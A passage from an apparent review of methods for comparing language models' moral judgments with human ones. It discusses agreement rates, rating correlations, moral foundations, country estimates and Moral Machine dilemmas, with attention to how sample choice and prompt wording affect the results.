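Even if people and a model both had exactly a 50% chance of saying "acceptable", two sets of 32 answers would differ by about 10 points on average by chance. The gaps of 22 to 34 points are well above that. Russo and colleagues also gave models samples of the values that people mention in their explanations, which reduced the average gap to 8 points, and to 5 points on the most divided dilemmas. The 5-point gap is smaller than chance alone should produce if the answers are independent, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

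### Choosing between two people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked 10 frontier models which of two people was morally better. In one round, each person had done one thing. In another, each person had one of 160 profiles made up of two actions. The researchers used the models' choices to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses.

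The sum of the ratings of two acts predicted 73% of the variation in how models rated a person who had done both. In one systematic exception, a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, such as someone who had saved a stranger from a fire and also punched a friend, ranked above a person with two minor virtues, even when the sums were about equal. The difference averaged 35 Elo points and was in the same direction in all 10 models. Because it compares two kinds of profile within each model, it doesn't depend on which people are sampled as a human reference.

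To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues showed 25 participants 10 pairs of profiles and counted how often the participants chose the person the models had rated higher.

| Type of pair | Individual choices matching the models | Range across the five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One person has much better acts | 91.2% | 84% to 96% |
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong, or two minor virtues | 62.4% | 56% to 72% |
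| All ten pairs | 76.8% | 56% to 96% |

By majority label, people and models agree on all 10 pairs. But if people's responses shifted 10 points away from the models' choices, the majority would stay the same on the five easy pairs and reverse on one to three of the others, lowering agreement to 70–90%. The smallest majority was 14 of 25 people, which could easily have reversed with another 25 participants, and even more easily with a national sample.

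Zhang and colleagues recognize this and describe people as divided on the harder pairs. The 95% interval for agreement on those pairs runs from 49% to 76%, so it isn't clear that people share the models' preference for extreme virtue. A researcher would need many more participants to find out whether they do, and how strongly. Preferably, the participants would rate both single acts and profiles, so that the human contrast could be calculated in the same way as the models'.

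### Is there a correct label?

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, so these questions have no correct label for a model to match. They consider this a more fundamental problem than unrepresentative crowdworkers. A perfect national sample would show what the country thinks, but a model could disagree with the country without being mistaken.

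They add that there is no neutral way to combine many people's judgments into one. Different methods give different results, and majority opinions can contradict each other even if every individual is consistent. In an invented case, Ana said she would help a friend move house but stayed at home with a cold. Three annotators agree that for Ana to have acted wrongly, she must have made a real promise and the cold must have been a poor excuse.

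| | Real promise? | Poor excuse? | Acted wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that matched all three majority labels would be inconsistent by the standard all three annotators accept, so a consistent model has to disagree with at least one of those labels.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. They count a model as reasonable if its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Researchers would still have to decide which verdicts are acceptable, probably by asking people again, though the boundaries of reasonable opinion may vary less between samples of people than the majority view does.

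The usual reply is that an agreement rate measures how often a model matches a stated group, not whether its judgments are morally true. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a pragmatic comparison point, and Jiang and colleagues say they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' judgments without necessarily endorsing them. This is a fair defense of the score, since a pollster can likewise report that 60% of people hold a view without sharing it.

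Scoring by agreement with human labels works less well for a system that gives moral verdicts, because someone who asks whether to report a colleague probably wants to know what they should do, rather than what American crowdworkers would say. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, accept that a model like Delphi could at best reproduce the views that the population supplying its labels held at the time. They argue that an average of those views is not a system of ethics, because moral norms change through debate and dissent. They also say that a model that tells users an act is wrong is making a normative judgment, even if its developers call it descriptive.

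Both sides have a point, but the objection is much stronger against a majority label that rests on 14 people out of 25 than against labels that pass a strict consensus filter. Such a filter leaves mostly cases that are at least clear, and Snoswell and colleagues allow that extreme cases may have a correct answer.

Evaluators who give this reply also need to name the group that supplied the labels. If a model matched 90% of the short commonsense labels in ETHICS, it would be accurate to say that it gave the same verdict as MTurk workers in three English-speaking countries on 90% of the cases on which at least four out of five workers agreed. "The model agrees with people 90% of the time" is a broader claim that needs evidence about the people and questions the benchmark left out.

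## Comparisons of average moral ratings

Most people would call both murder and lying wrong, so both get the same majority label, even though people consider murder far worse. Ratings preserve that difference. To use them, researchers average the human ratings of each item, compare the model's rating with that average, and usually report the correlation across items.

### A correlation of 0.95

The best-known result of this kind comes from the 2023 paper *Can AI language models replace human participants?* Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 (the same version that Park and colleagues tested) 16 example scenarios and asked it to rate 464 others. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings from five published papers. Earlier work on older models, which only classified acts as immoral or not, had reached 0.79. Dillion and colleagues checked that the model hadn't simply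 memorized the scenarios, but they called the finding "just one anecdote" and made no strong claims about how human-like such models are.

The human averages come from five papers, each with a different set of raters. One paper examined employees' misbehaviour outside work, such as yelling at a server. Another examined whether bad deeds seem less bad when people encounter them repeatedly, and a third examined how audiences judge fictional characters. The other two provided short descriptions for other researchers to use. *Impression formation stimuli* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2022) contains 160 statements about behaviour, and Clifford and colleagues (2015) published a set of moral violations.

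Dillion and colleagues don't describe the raters in any of the five papers. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, says Clifford and colleagues' raters were a nationally representative sample of Americans surveyed through the company Qualtrics. That suggests they were volunteers from commercial panels, chosen to fill quotas, rather than a random sample.

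In Mickelberg and colleagues' set, the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups. Which people a model is compared with probably has little effect on the correlation, but only because a correlation doesn't reflect much of what makes one group's ratings different from another's.

### What a stricter sample would change

As in the earlier trolley example, a uniform shift leaves a correlation unchanged. If a national sample rates every item *c* points lower than the crowdworkers did, each item keeps its distance from the average of all the items, and a correlation uses only those distances. But the gap between the model's rating *m* and the people's rating *h* changes on every item:

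*m* − (*h* − *c*) = (*m* − *h*) + *c*

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues collected new human ratings for 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios. They recruited 400 Americans on Prolific and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. About half of them rated the original scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-4o-mini rated each scenario 10 times.

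People considered 16 of the acts good and 14 bad. The first row of the table uses the averages that Schröder and colleagues published for each item. The second shows what would happen if a national sample were half a point stricter about every act.

| | Correlation | Average gap, good acts | Average gap, bad acts | Average gap, all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific raters | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
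| Half a point stricter | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The overall gap barely changes because GPT-4o-mini rates good acts more generously than people do and bad acts more harshly. A stricter sample of people therefore widens the gap on good acts and narrows it on bad ones. These effects offset each other only if the test set is balanced. In a test made up only of moral violations, the same shift in human ratings would cut the measured gap almost in half.

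The correlation would also stay high, at about 0.94, if each of the 30 human averages moved up or down at random by a full point. This is because the items form two clusters that are far apart. The good acts have human averages between 2.4 and 3.4, and the bad acts between −3.5 and −2.0. Any model that puts the two clusters in the right order will get a high correlation, however it rates the items within each one.

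Within the clusters, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.56 among the bad acts and −0.1 among the good ones. The narrow range of ratings in each cluster makes a high correlation harder to achieve, but the overall correlation of 0.99 mostly shows that the model can tell good acts from bad ones. Dillion and colleagues' full set of 464 scenarios varied more in intensity, so their correlation probably reflects some finer distinctions too. But if women had rated every act a full point more harshly than men, GPT-3.5's ratings would have correlated equally well with both groups', because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation.

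### Models that are too extreme

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work on fictional characters was among Dillion and colleagues' five papers, later looked directly at the gaps between models' and people's ratings. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), Grizzard and colleagues had GPT-4o and the GPT-3.5 version from Dillion and colleagues' study rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, then compared the results with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

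Ohio State University doesn't describe how the team recruited the 940 raters. Recruitment matters most for the count of 52, which depends on how close each human average is to the model's rating. A somewhat stricter sample would remove some gaps and create others. The count also depends on the number of raters. If all 940 rated every situation and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2, a gap of only 0.13 points would be statistically significant. The university calls the gaps meaningful as well as clear, but the count alone doesn't show how large they are.

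The finding that models are too extreme is less sensitive to the choice of human raters, because it depends on the gap between ratings of good and bad acts, not on their absolute levels. In Schröder and colleagues' data, crowdworkers rated the average good act 5.7 points above the average bad act, while GPT-4o-mini rated it 7.5 points above. If a national sample rated every act lower by the same amount, both gaps would stay the same. The difference between them would disappear only if the national sample separated good from bad more sharply than the crowdworkers did.

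A more varied sample of people would probably make the models look more extreme. Suppose that 80% of people give an act the worst possible rating, −4, and the other 20% give it 0, for an average of −3.2. A model that always gives the most common human answer will rate the act −4 and look 0.8 points too harsh, although it agrees with four out of five people. The standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's repeated ratings was below 0.3 on all but one of the original items, while the standard deviation of people's ratings was between 1 and 2.4. Much of the models' apparent extremeness could therefore come from comparing a single consistent rater with the average of many people who disagree. Dillion and colleagues similarly warn that a language model can stand in for only one participant.

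Grizzard and colleagues also found that the models used very few different scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine distinct scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages had 57 distinct values. Part of this gap arises because an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while a single answer usually has to be a whole number. Even so, the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. The number of distinct model scores doesn't depend on the human sample, and people in a national sample would almost certainly have seen those situations as different too.

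### Small rewordings

The other half of Schröder and colleagues' participants rated altered versions of the 30 scenarios, which kept most of the words but changed the meaning. In one original scenario, Person X cuts off an elder's beard to shame him. Changing one letter turns "shame" into "shave". With that change, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from −3.90 to −3.82.

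This design uses a comparison of ratings to test contrasts. The table shows how far an item's average rating moved, ignoring direction, and the models' correlations with people.

| | Average movement | Correlation, original items | Correlation, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
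| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

People's average rating changed sign between the two wordings of eight items, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated both about 3.8. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did no better than the original Llama model.

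The large fall in the correlations exaggerates the change in the models. Rewording moved many of the human averages towards zero, so the two distant clusters disappeared and the standard deviation of the averages across items fell from 2.9 to 1.3. A model that had never made fine distinctions would lose much of its correlation for that reason alone. The average movement is better evidence because it compares each item with its own earlier version.

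A national sample might react less strongly than these Prolific workers. In Peyton and colleagues' retests, effects in the expected direction averaged 49% of their earlier size. If the change in human ratings shrank that much, it would be about 1.1 points, still well above the figures for the two GPT models but slightly below those for Llama and Centaur. The claim that people respond more strongly is therefore very safe for the GPT models and a little less so for the other two. But a fall of that size seems unlikely, since Peyton and colleagues attributed the smaller effects to inattention, and Schröder and colleagues had excluded people who failed a check. The general public would probably also judge shaming an elder differently from shaving him.

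The wording of the items raises more serious doubts than the sample does. Several items are absurd, such as one about a husband who stops his wife from leaving earth or meeting aliens. Both people and models were told that strange words weren't mistakes, but a model may still treat an odd word as a typing error and rate the sentence it expects. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalize to similar text rather than to similar meaning, which fits the results for GPT-4o-mini. However, that model didn't ignore every change in meaning, since its rating changed by 2.4 points when a trap for stray cats became a trap for rats. All four models are also well behind those now available, and finding out whether newer models still overlook such changes would require rerunning the test.

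Before anyone ran this experiment, the philosophers Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) raised the underlying worry in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*. They imagine a model that gives a surprising answer to a new scenario. The answer might reveal how people would judge the case, or the model might have reacted to something irrelevant in the prompt. Researchers can only find out which by asking people, and then they no longer need the model's answer as a substitute. The high correlation on old scenarios doesn't show whether the model's answer to the new one matches people's judgments.

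Harding and colleagues also point out that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes towards gay rights did in the 2000s. A model's training data reflects opinion from some past period, as do human averages. The five papers behind Dillion and colleagues' correlation appeared between 2015 and 2022, so replacing their raters with a national sample today would change when the ratings were collected as well as who gave them. If the averages changed, a researcher would need to separate the effects of time and sample before attributing the difference to the use of crowdworkers.

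### Ratings grouped by moral foundation

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average across all items, so some evaluators group the items by the kind of wrong involved. Many use moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. It divides moral intuitions into basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. American liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weight the concerns more evenly.

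Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies the 116 short scenarios collected by Clifford and colleagues. Nearly all the scenarios describe a violation of one moral foundation. In a loyalty scenario, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A few describe someone who only breaks a social convention, for example by refusing to replace an old rotary phone. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). For each foundation, Kirgis averaged the gap between the model's rating and the average human rating.

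The models and people roughly agreed on which foundations mattered most. But on average the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty. Dillion and colleagues had noticed an example in GPT-3.5, which didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, although people did. Their set included Clifford and colleagues' scenarios, so similar material can produce both a very high correlation and a consistent political slant.

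Kirgis's human reference is closer to a national sample than most, but a better sample could still change some of the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 0.2 points harsher than people on care and 0.5 points more lenient on loyalty. If a random sample turned out to be 0.3 points stricter on everything, the model would be 0.1 points too lenient on care and 0.8 points too lenient on loyalty. It would no longer overrate care, but it would still put more weight on care relative to loyalty than people do, by the same 0.7 points. Kirgis's claim of a liberal slant depends mainly on such relative differences, so it should still hold if human ratings shifted uniformly.

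A sample with a different political mix could shift the average ratings for care and loyalty in opposite directions. The effect is probably small, because politics only weakly predicted moral concerns in Klein and colleagues' data. Those data are only a rough guide, though, since people's views about which concerns matter in general may not predict how they rate particular acts.

Careless answers could also account for some of the gaps between human and model averages. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who answer at random average 2. If a tenth of participants did so, an act that everyone else rated 0 would average 0.2, and one that everyone else rated 3.5 would average 3.35. Most of the models rated breaches of social convention at about 0, below the human average. Some of that difference may come from participants who weren't reading the questions, rather than from participants who thought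 the breaches were morally wrong.

Kirgis also reports that each company's larger and more capable models were further from people than its smaller ones. This claim is more sensitive to the human sample than the others are. The larger models gave less weight to loyalty and authority, and more to care, fairness and liberty. Whether that shift takes them further from people depends on which people were sampled. Suppose a smaller model rates loyalty violations at 2.3 on average and a larger one at 2.0. The larger model is further from a national average of 2.5, but it would be closer to an average of 1.9 from a younger, more liberal group of crowdworkers. An evaluator who replaced the national sample with crowdworkers could thus report that larger models are becoming more human-like, using the same model ratings.

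Kirgis calls the findings provocative but preliminary, partly because they rest on a single group of human respondents, and recommends combining several samples. The loyalty gap may exist because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train their models to be honest. If so, the gap might be much smaller when loyalty doesn't require hiding the truth.

### Estimates of national averages

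A model has only one set of ratings of its own, which can't match both Sweden's average and Nigeria's if the two differ. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Zewail and colleagues instead asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire. Like Hewitt and colleagues' forecasts of experiments, this tests what models know about people rather than how the models themselves judge.

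The human data came from 90,802 people, who rated statements about six moral concerns from 1 to 5. Zewail and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's mix of age and sex. They mainly tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their errors were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

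Zewail and colleagues measured the overall error for each country with the Euclidean distance, which combines the six gaps into one number:

distance = √(sum of the squared gaps)

This measure is sensitive to an equal shift in all the ratings, which a correlation ignores. If a model reproduces a country's profile but rates all six concerns 0.3 points too low, the correlation across concerns is 1.0 and the distance is √(6 × 0.3²), or about 0.73. Part of the pattern could therefore reflect how people use rating scales. In some countries, survey participants are more inclined to agree with statements or choose high numbers whatever the subject, which would raise all six averages. A model whose ratings didn't reflect this tendency would seem to underestimate the country's moral values. Comparing the profiles, for example by how far purity is above or below care in each country, would remove that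 part of the error.

Since the participants answered online, they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for this. The effect on the conclusions differs from one concern to another:

- The models underestimated purity in most countries, especially less Western ones. If people who are offline care more about purity than those who are online, as seems likely, a probability sample would have a higher average and the models' error would be larger.
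- The models overestimated authority in Western countries. Online volunteers may be less deferential than other people, in which case a probability sample would have a higher average and the error would be smaller.

The finding about purity is therefore the more secure of the two. Zewail and colleagues also surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries, using local languages for both the survey and the model prompts, and again found that the models underestimated non-Western values. A questionnaire based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern. These replications make it unlikely that translation or one theory's choice of questions explains the result, though they don't rule out differences in how people use the scale.

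## Comparisons with the Moral Machine

The largest set of human answers that evaluators use consists of choices rather than ratings. The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe the site and its results. (The same team later published the 42-country trolley study.)

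Each dilemma showed two possible crashes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and asked what the car should do. The two groups at risk could differ in species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three of the nine attributes were whether saving a group required a swerve, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session, two focusing on each of the first six attributes and one entirely random.

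According to Nature Research's *Reporting Summary* (2018), 2.3 million people took part in the Moral Machine between June 2016 and December 2017. They made 39.6 million decisions, about 35 million of which are used in the main results. The participants were internet users who chose to visit the site, and none came from MTurk. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues think the sample resembles the connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars.

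### What an AMCE measures

Awad and colleagues summarize the influence of each attribute with an AMCE. For age, it is the probability that visitors spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an elderly one, averaged over everything else that varies:

AMCE = Σ *w*(*x*) × [P(spared | young, *x*) − P(spared | elderly, *x*)]

Here *x* is a combination of the other attributes, and *w*(*x*) is the share of dilemmas with that combination. Suppose that half the age dilemmas have one character on each side and half have five. Visitors spare the young side 80% of the time in the small dilemmas and 70% of the time in the large ones, so

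AMCE = 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.50

If 80% of the dilemmas were small, the AMCE would be 0.56, even though nobody's choices had changed. Comparing people with models therefore requires giving both the same mix of dilemmas.

The real AMCE for age was 0.49, which means that when a young group faces an elderly one, the young group survives (1 + 0.49)/2, or about 75%, of the time. It doesn't mean that 49% of people prefer to spare the young. The same result could occur if half of the visitors always spared the young and the other half chose at random, if every visitor spared the young three times out of four, or if three-quarters always spared the young and a quarter always spared the elderly.

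An average marginal component effect (AMCE) is a contrast, and a forced choice removes one of the problems with comparing levels. One sample can't be stricter than another overall, because somebody dies whatever the visitor chooses. A new sample changes an AMCE only if its members weight the attribute differently.

### How much the volunteers matter

Awad and colleagues reweighted their American participants to match national demographics, and they cite the result as one of several signs that the data are reliable. Their other analyses suggest that such reweighting should change little. They looked at age, education, sex, income, politics and religion among the 492,921 visitors who supplied all the necessary details. No characteristic shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none split visitors into groups with opposite preferences.

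Respondents' sex had one of the larger effects. Men were 0.06 less inclined than women to spare female characters and 0.09 more inclined to spare humans over pets. Raising the share of women among respondents from 27% to 51% would therefore increase the preference for sparing women by only 0.24 × 0.06, or about 0.01, and reduce the preference for sparing humans over pets by about 0.02.

Unmeasured differences between the visitors and other people would have to be very large to reverse a strong preference. If 30% of a country's adults favoured the young as strongly as the visitors did, the other 70% would have to favour the elderly, with an average AMCE below −0.21, to bring the national figure below zero.

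The choice of country matters more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia. The preference for sparing humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American.

### When people can choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked people whether self-driving cars should kill children to save elderly people, kill elderly people to save children, or treat their lives equally, an option the Moral Machine didn't offer. About 80% chose equal treatment. It was also the most popular answer to the other questions, except the one about saving many people or few.

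The difference between Bigman and Gray's results and the Moral Machine's seems to come mostly from the question rather than from more egalitarian participants. Bigman and Gray also ran a version without the equality option, and its results closely matched the Moral Machine's.

Some people who want equal treatment must still favour children when they have to choose. If the 80% who want equal treatment had tossed a coin in a forced choice and the other 20% had all spared the children, the children would have survived 0.8 × 50% + 20% = 60% of the time. The AMCE would then have been 0.2, less than half the Moral Machine's figure.

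Awad and colleagues object to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. The first two options contained the word "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray's second study used less positive wording, equality answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Even a fall of 27 points from 80% would leave a 53% majority for equality, so the wording can't explain the whole result.

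Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each attribute after making their choices, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equality was the most common setting for fitness, sex, swerving and passengers versus pedestrians, where preferences in the dilemmas had been weak, but not for species, number, age or legal crossing, where they had been strong. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status, where visitors had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but favoured equality on the sliders.

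Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices, so the sliders are not a neutral test either. Someone who had spared children had to move the slider to express a belief in equality. More than 99% moved at least one slider, and the pattern was similar among those who had moved the relevant one. The starting point may still have influenced where they stopped.

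Changing the question moved people's answers by tens of percentage points, while correcting the balance of men and women moved them by a point or two. An evaluator who replaced the visitors with a national sample but kept the forced choice would not fix the larger problem.

### Models in the same dilemmas

*The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned the dilemmas into text and had four models choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared some of people's main preferences, as did PaLM 2 and Llama 2, though less clearly. GPT-4 favoured humans, larger groups and law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than people did. PaLM 2 slightly preferred saving fewer people. When asked why, it often replied that fewer people would die, even when its choice killed the larger group. This AMCE may therefore reflect confusion rather than an unusual moral view.

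*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) soon extended the method to 52 models. The table gives rounded AMCEs for people, for most versions of GPT-4o, and for a model that differs sharply from one or both. A positive number means a preference for the group named in the first column.

| Spare | People | GPT-4o | A contrasting model |
|---|---|---|---|
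| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | Llama 3.2 3B: below −0.1 |
| More characters | 0.7 | 0.7 | Gemma 2 9B: −0.4 |
| Young over elderly | 0.5 | 0.2 | GPT-3.5, later versions: 0 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.4 | 0.8 | Gemma models: 0 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | Claude 3 Opus: −0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.1 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash 001: −0.7 |

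Bin Ahmad and Takemoto summarize the nine gaps between a model and people with the Euclidean distance, as Zewail and colleagues did for moral concerns. The model closest to people was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, at 0.6. Llama models with 70 billion parameters were at 0.7 to 0.8, GPT-4o was at 0.9 to 1.0, Claude 3 Opus was at 1.2, and the two smaller Gemma 2 models were at 2.0. Newer versions weren't consistently closer to people.

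These distances are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that chose at random would have nine AMCEs of zero, so its distance would be the square root of the sum of people's squared AMCEs, or between 1.1 and 1.2. Claude 3 Opus has clear preferences but is therefore about as far from people as that random model. In one multilingual study that used a closely related measure, models that answered at random also scored better than GPT-3.5.

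A thoughtful person could also score badly, because the distance penalizes consistency, as a comparison with average ratings does. Someone who always spared humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, and who ignored the other attributes, would be about 0.9 from the average, even though most people share all three preferences.

The most recent rerun is Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which covers 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Distance fell with model size, but slowly. Ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 21%:

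distance ∝ size^−0.10

Models that reasoned at length before answering gave judgments closer to people's, and the difference was larger among small models. The simplest version of the fitted relationship implies a distance from people's judgments of about 1.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 1,000 billion. It also implies that models with fewer than roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters are further from people's judgments than random answers are. Part of the apparent moral improvement with size may be the loss of arbitrary biases found in small models, such as a preference for one answer label.

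### Different prompts, opposite results

Studies comparing the same model with the same human data can reach very different results. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) gave models 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages, using the Moral Machine website's translations. Llama 3 70B's choices were the furthest from people's. It spared smaller groups, pets, people of low status and passengers, while people made the opposite choice on all four. Its distance from people was about 2.0 when converted to the scale used above, but 0.7 in bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, where it was among the closest models.

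The prompts are a likely reason the results differ. Takemoto's 2024 prompt asked which case was better for autonomous driving. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to choose scenario "1" or "2". If a model took the number to mean the group to save rather than the crash to choose, its preferences would appear reversed. GPT-3.5 also preferred to save fewer characters in their test but more in Takemoto's. Vida and colleagues suspect that the wording caused the difference, but they didn't test this.

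Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tried to avoid such ambiguity by listing the two groups as bullet points, in both orders, and having the model complete a sentence about which group the car "should save". They tested 19 models in 107 languages and found no general tendency for models to match people better in widely spoken languages.

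Jin and colleagues compared six percentages, such as how often a model saves humans rather than pets, instead of AMCEs. Only three models had a distance from human preferences below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, including Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini, which tended to make the same choice every time, had the largest distance. But choosing by coin flip would give a distance of a little over 0.5, if people's AMCEs are converted into percentages as above. A low distance could therefore mean that a model weighs lives much as people do, or that its answers are erratic.

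When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the question five ways for two Llama 3 models, at least four of the five answers agreed in 76% of cases, which is moderately reassuring. Llama 2 7B was much less consistent when Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's 2024 experiment on it. They reproduced the original AMCEs almost exactly, but nearly every preference reversed when they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer.

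A fixed preference for one label produced AMCEs here because Takemoto's scenarios were unbalanced. It shouldn't produce any, since it has nothing to do with who is at risk. In the dilemmas about number, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would thus have an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for saving more characters, not far below people's. The same model would have an AMCE of about −0.5 for saving humans over pets. Passengers always appeared under one label and pedestrians under the other, so a preference for either group could not be distinguished from a preference for its label.

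In later studies, bin Ahmad and Takemoto, and Takemoto alone, say they follow the 2024 method for generating scenarios. If they kept the imbalance, some of their results could also reflect labels. The result for passengers versus pedestrians is especially suspect. Its AMCE went from −0.7 to 0.7 between two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could be a moral reversal or just a switch from one label to the other. In the 2026 study, Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg only for the general point that other prompts might change the numbers, and expects the direction of the trends to hold.

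Oh and Demberg also balanced the scenarios and tested more models. Several small ones then had AMCEs near zero on many attributes. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had clear preferences on some, though often different from those in Takemoto's study. To see which were stable, Oh and Demberg took dilemmas that varied in one main attribute and compared the answer to the original prompt with the answers to a modified prompt under each pair of labels. They counted the answer as changed unless all three matched, so a coin would "change" 75% of the time. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B over seven modifications, most of them trivial:

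| Attribute | People's AMCE | Model's answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.6 | 16% |
| Number | 0.7 | 22% |
| Social status | 0.3 | 45% |
| Age | 0.5 | 59% |
| Fitness | 0.2 | 59% |
| Sex | 0.1 | 70% |

The model's preferences for humans and larger groups are reasonably stable. Its answers about men and women are close to coin-tossing.

Oh and Demberg conclude that current models can't reason reliably about such dilemmas. They rule out simple confusion about the format, at least for Llama 3.1 70B, which answered correctly more than 99% of the time with the original labels when one case killed people and the other killed nobody. But unstable answers can also come from indifference. A person who thinks sex shouldn't matter might save a man one day and a woman the next, and nobody gave people the relabelled dilemmas, so we don't know how stable their answers would be. Indifference is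 a poor explanation for Llama 2 7B, whose preferences depended on the label for nearly all attributes.

### What a national sample could change

The claim that GPT-4 and GPT-4o favour humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, would almost certainly hold with a national sample. The human preferences are strong, every demographic group that Awad and colleagues examined shares them, and a similar pattern appears on the sliders. GPT-4's AMCEs for both attributes are above 0.9, so it is also fairly safe to say that it exaggerates these preferences. The uncertainty about whether a model shares people's preference for the young comes mainly from the model. A national sample would very probably still favour the young, but Llama 3.1 70B's answers on age depend heavily on the prompt.

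Rankings by distance have the same kind of limit as agreement rates. If a new sample moves the human AMCEs by a total distance *d*, no model's distance can change by more than *d*, and no lead by more than 2*d*. Suppose that each of the nine human AMCEs moved by 0.05, more than twice as much as correcting the share of women would move any of those calculated above. Then

*d* = √(9 × 0.05²) = 0.15

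and any lead of more than 0.3 would be safe. The best version of GPT-4 would stay ahead of Claude 3 Opus (0.6 against 1.2), but it could swap places with the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The broad relationship between size and distance would probably survive as well, because the fitted distance halves over the range of sizes. A different country could move the human AMCEs much further. As Takemoto points out, the human data are predominantly Western, and the relationship might look different against another region's preferences.

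Claims about weak preferences are the least secure. An AMCE of 0.1 for pedestrians over passengers corresponds to a split of 55% to 45%, so a modest change in the sample could bring it to zero or reverse it. If it reversed, a model with an AMCE of −0.05 would agree with people instead of contradicting them. A model at −0.7 would still be far from people, whichever group a national sample favored.

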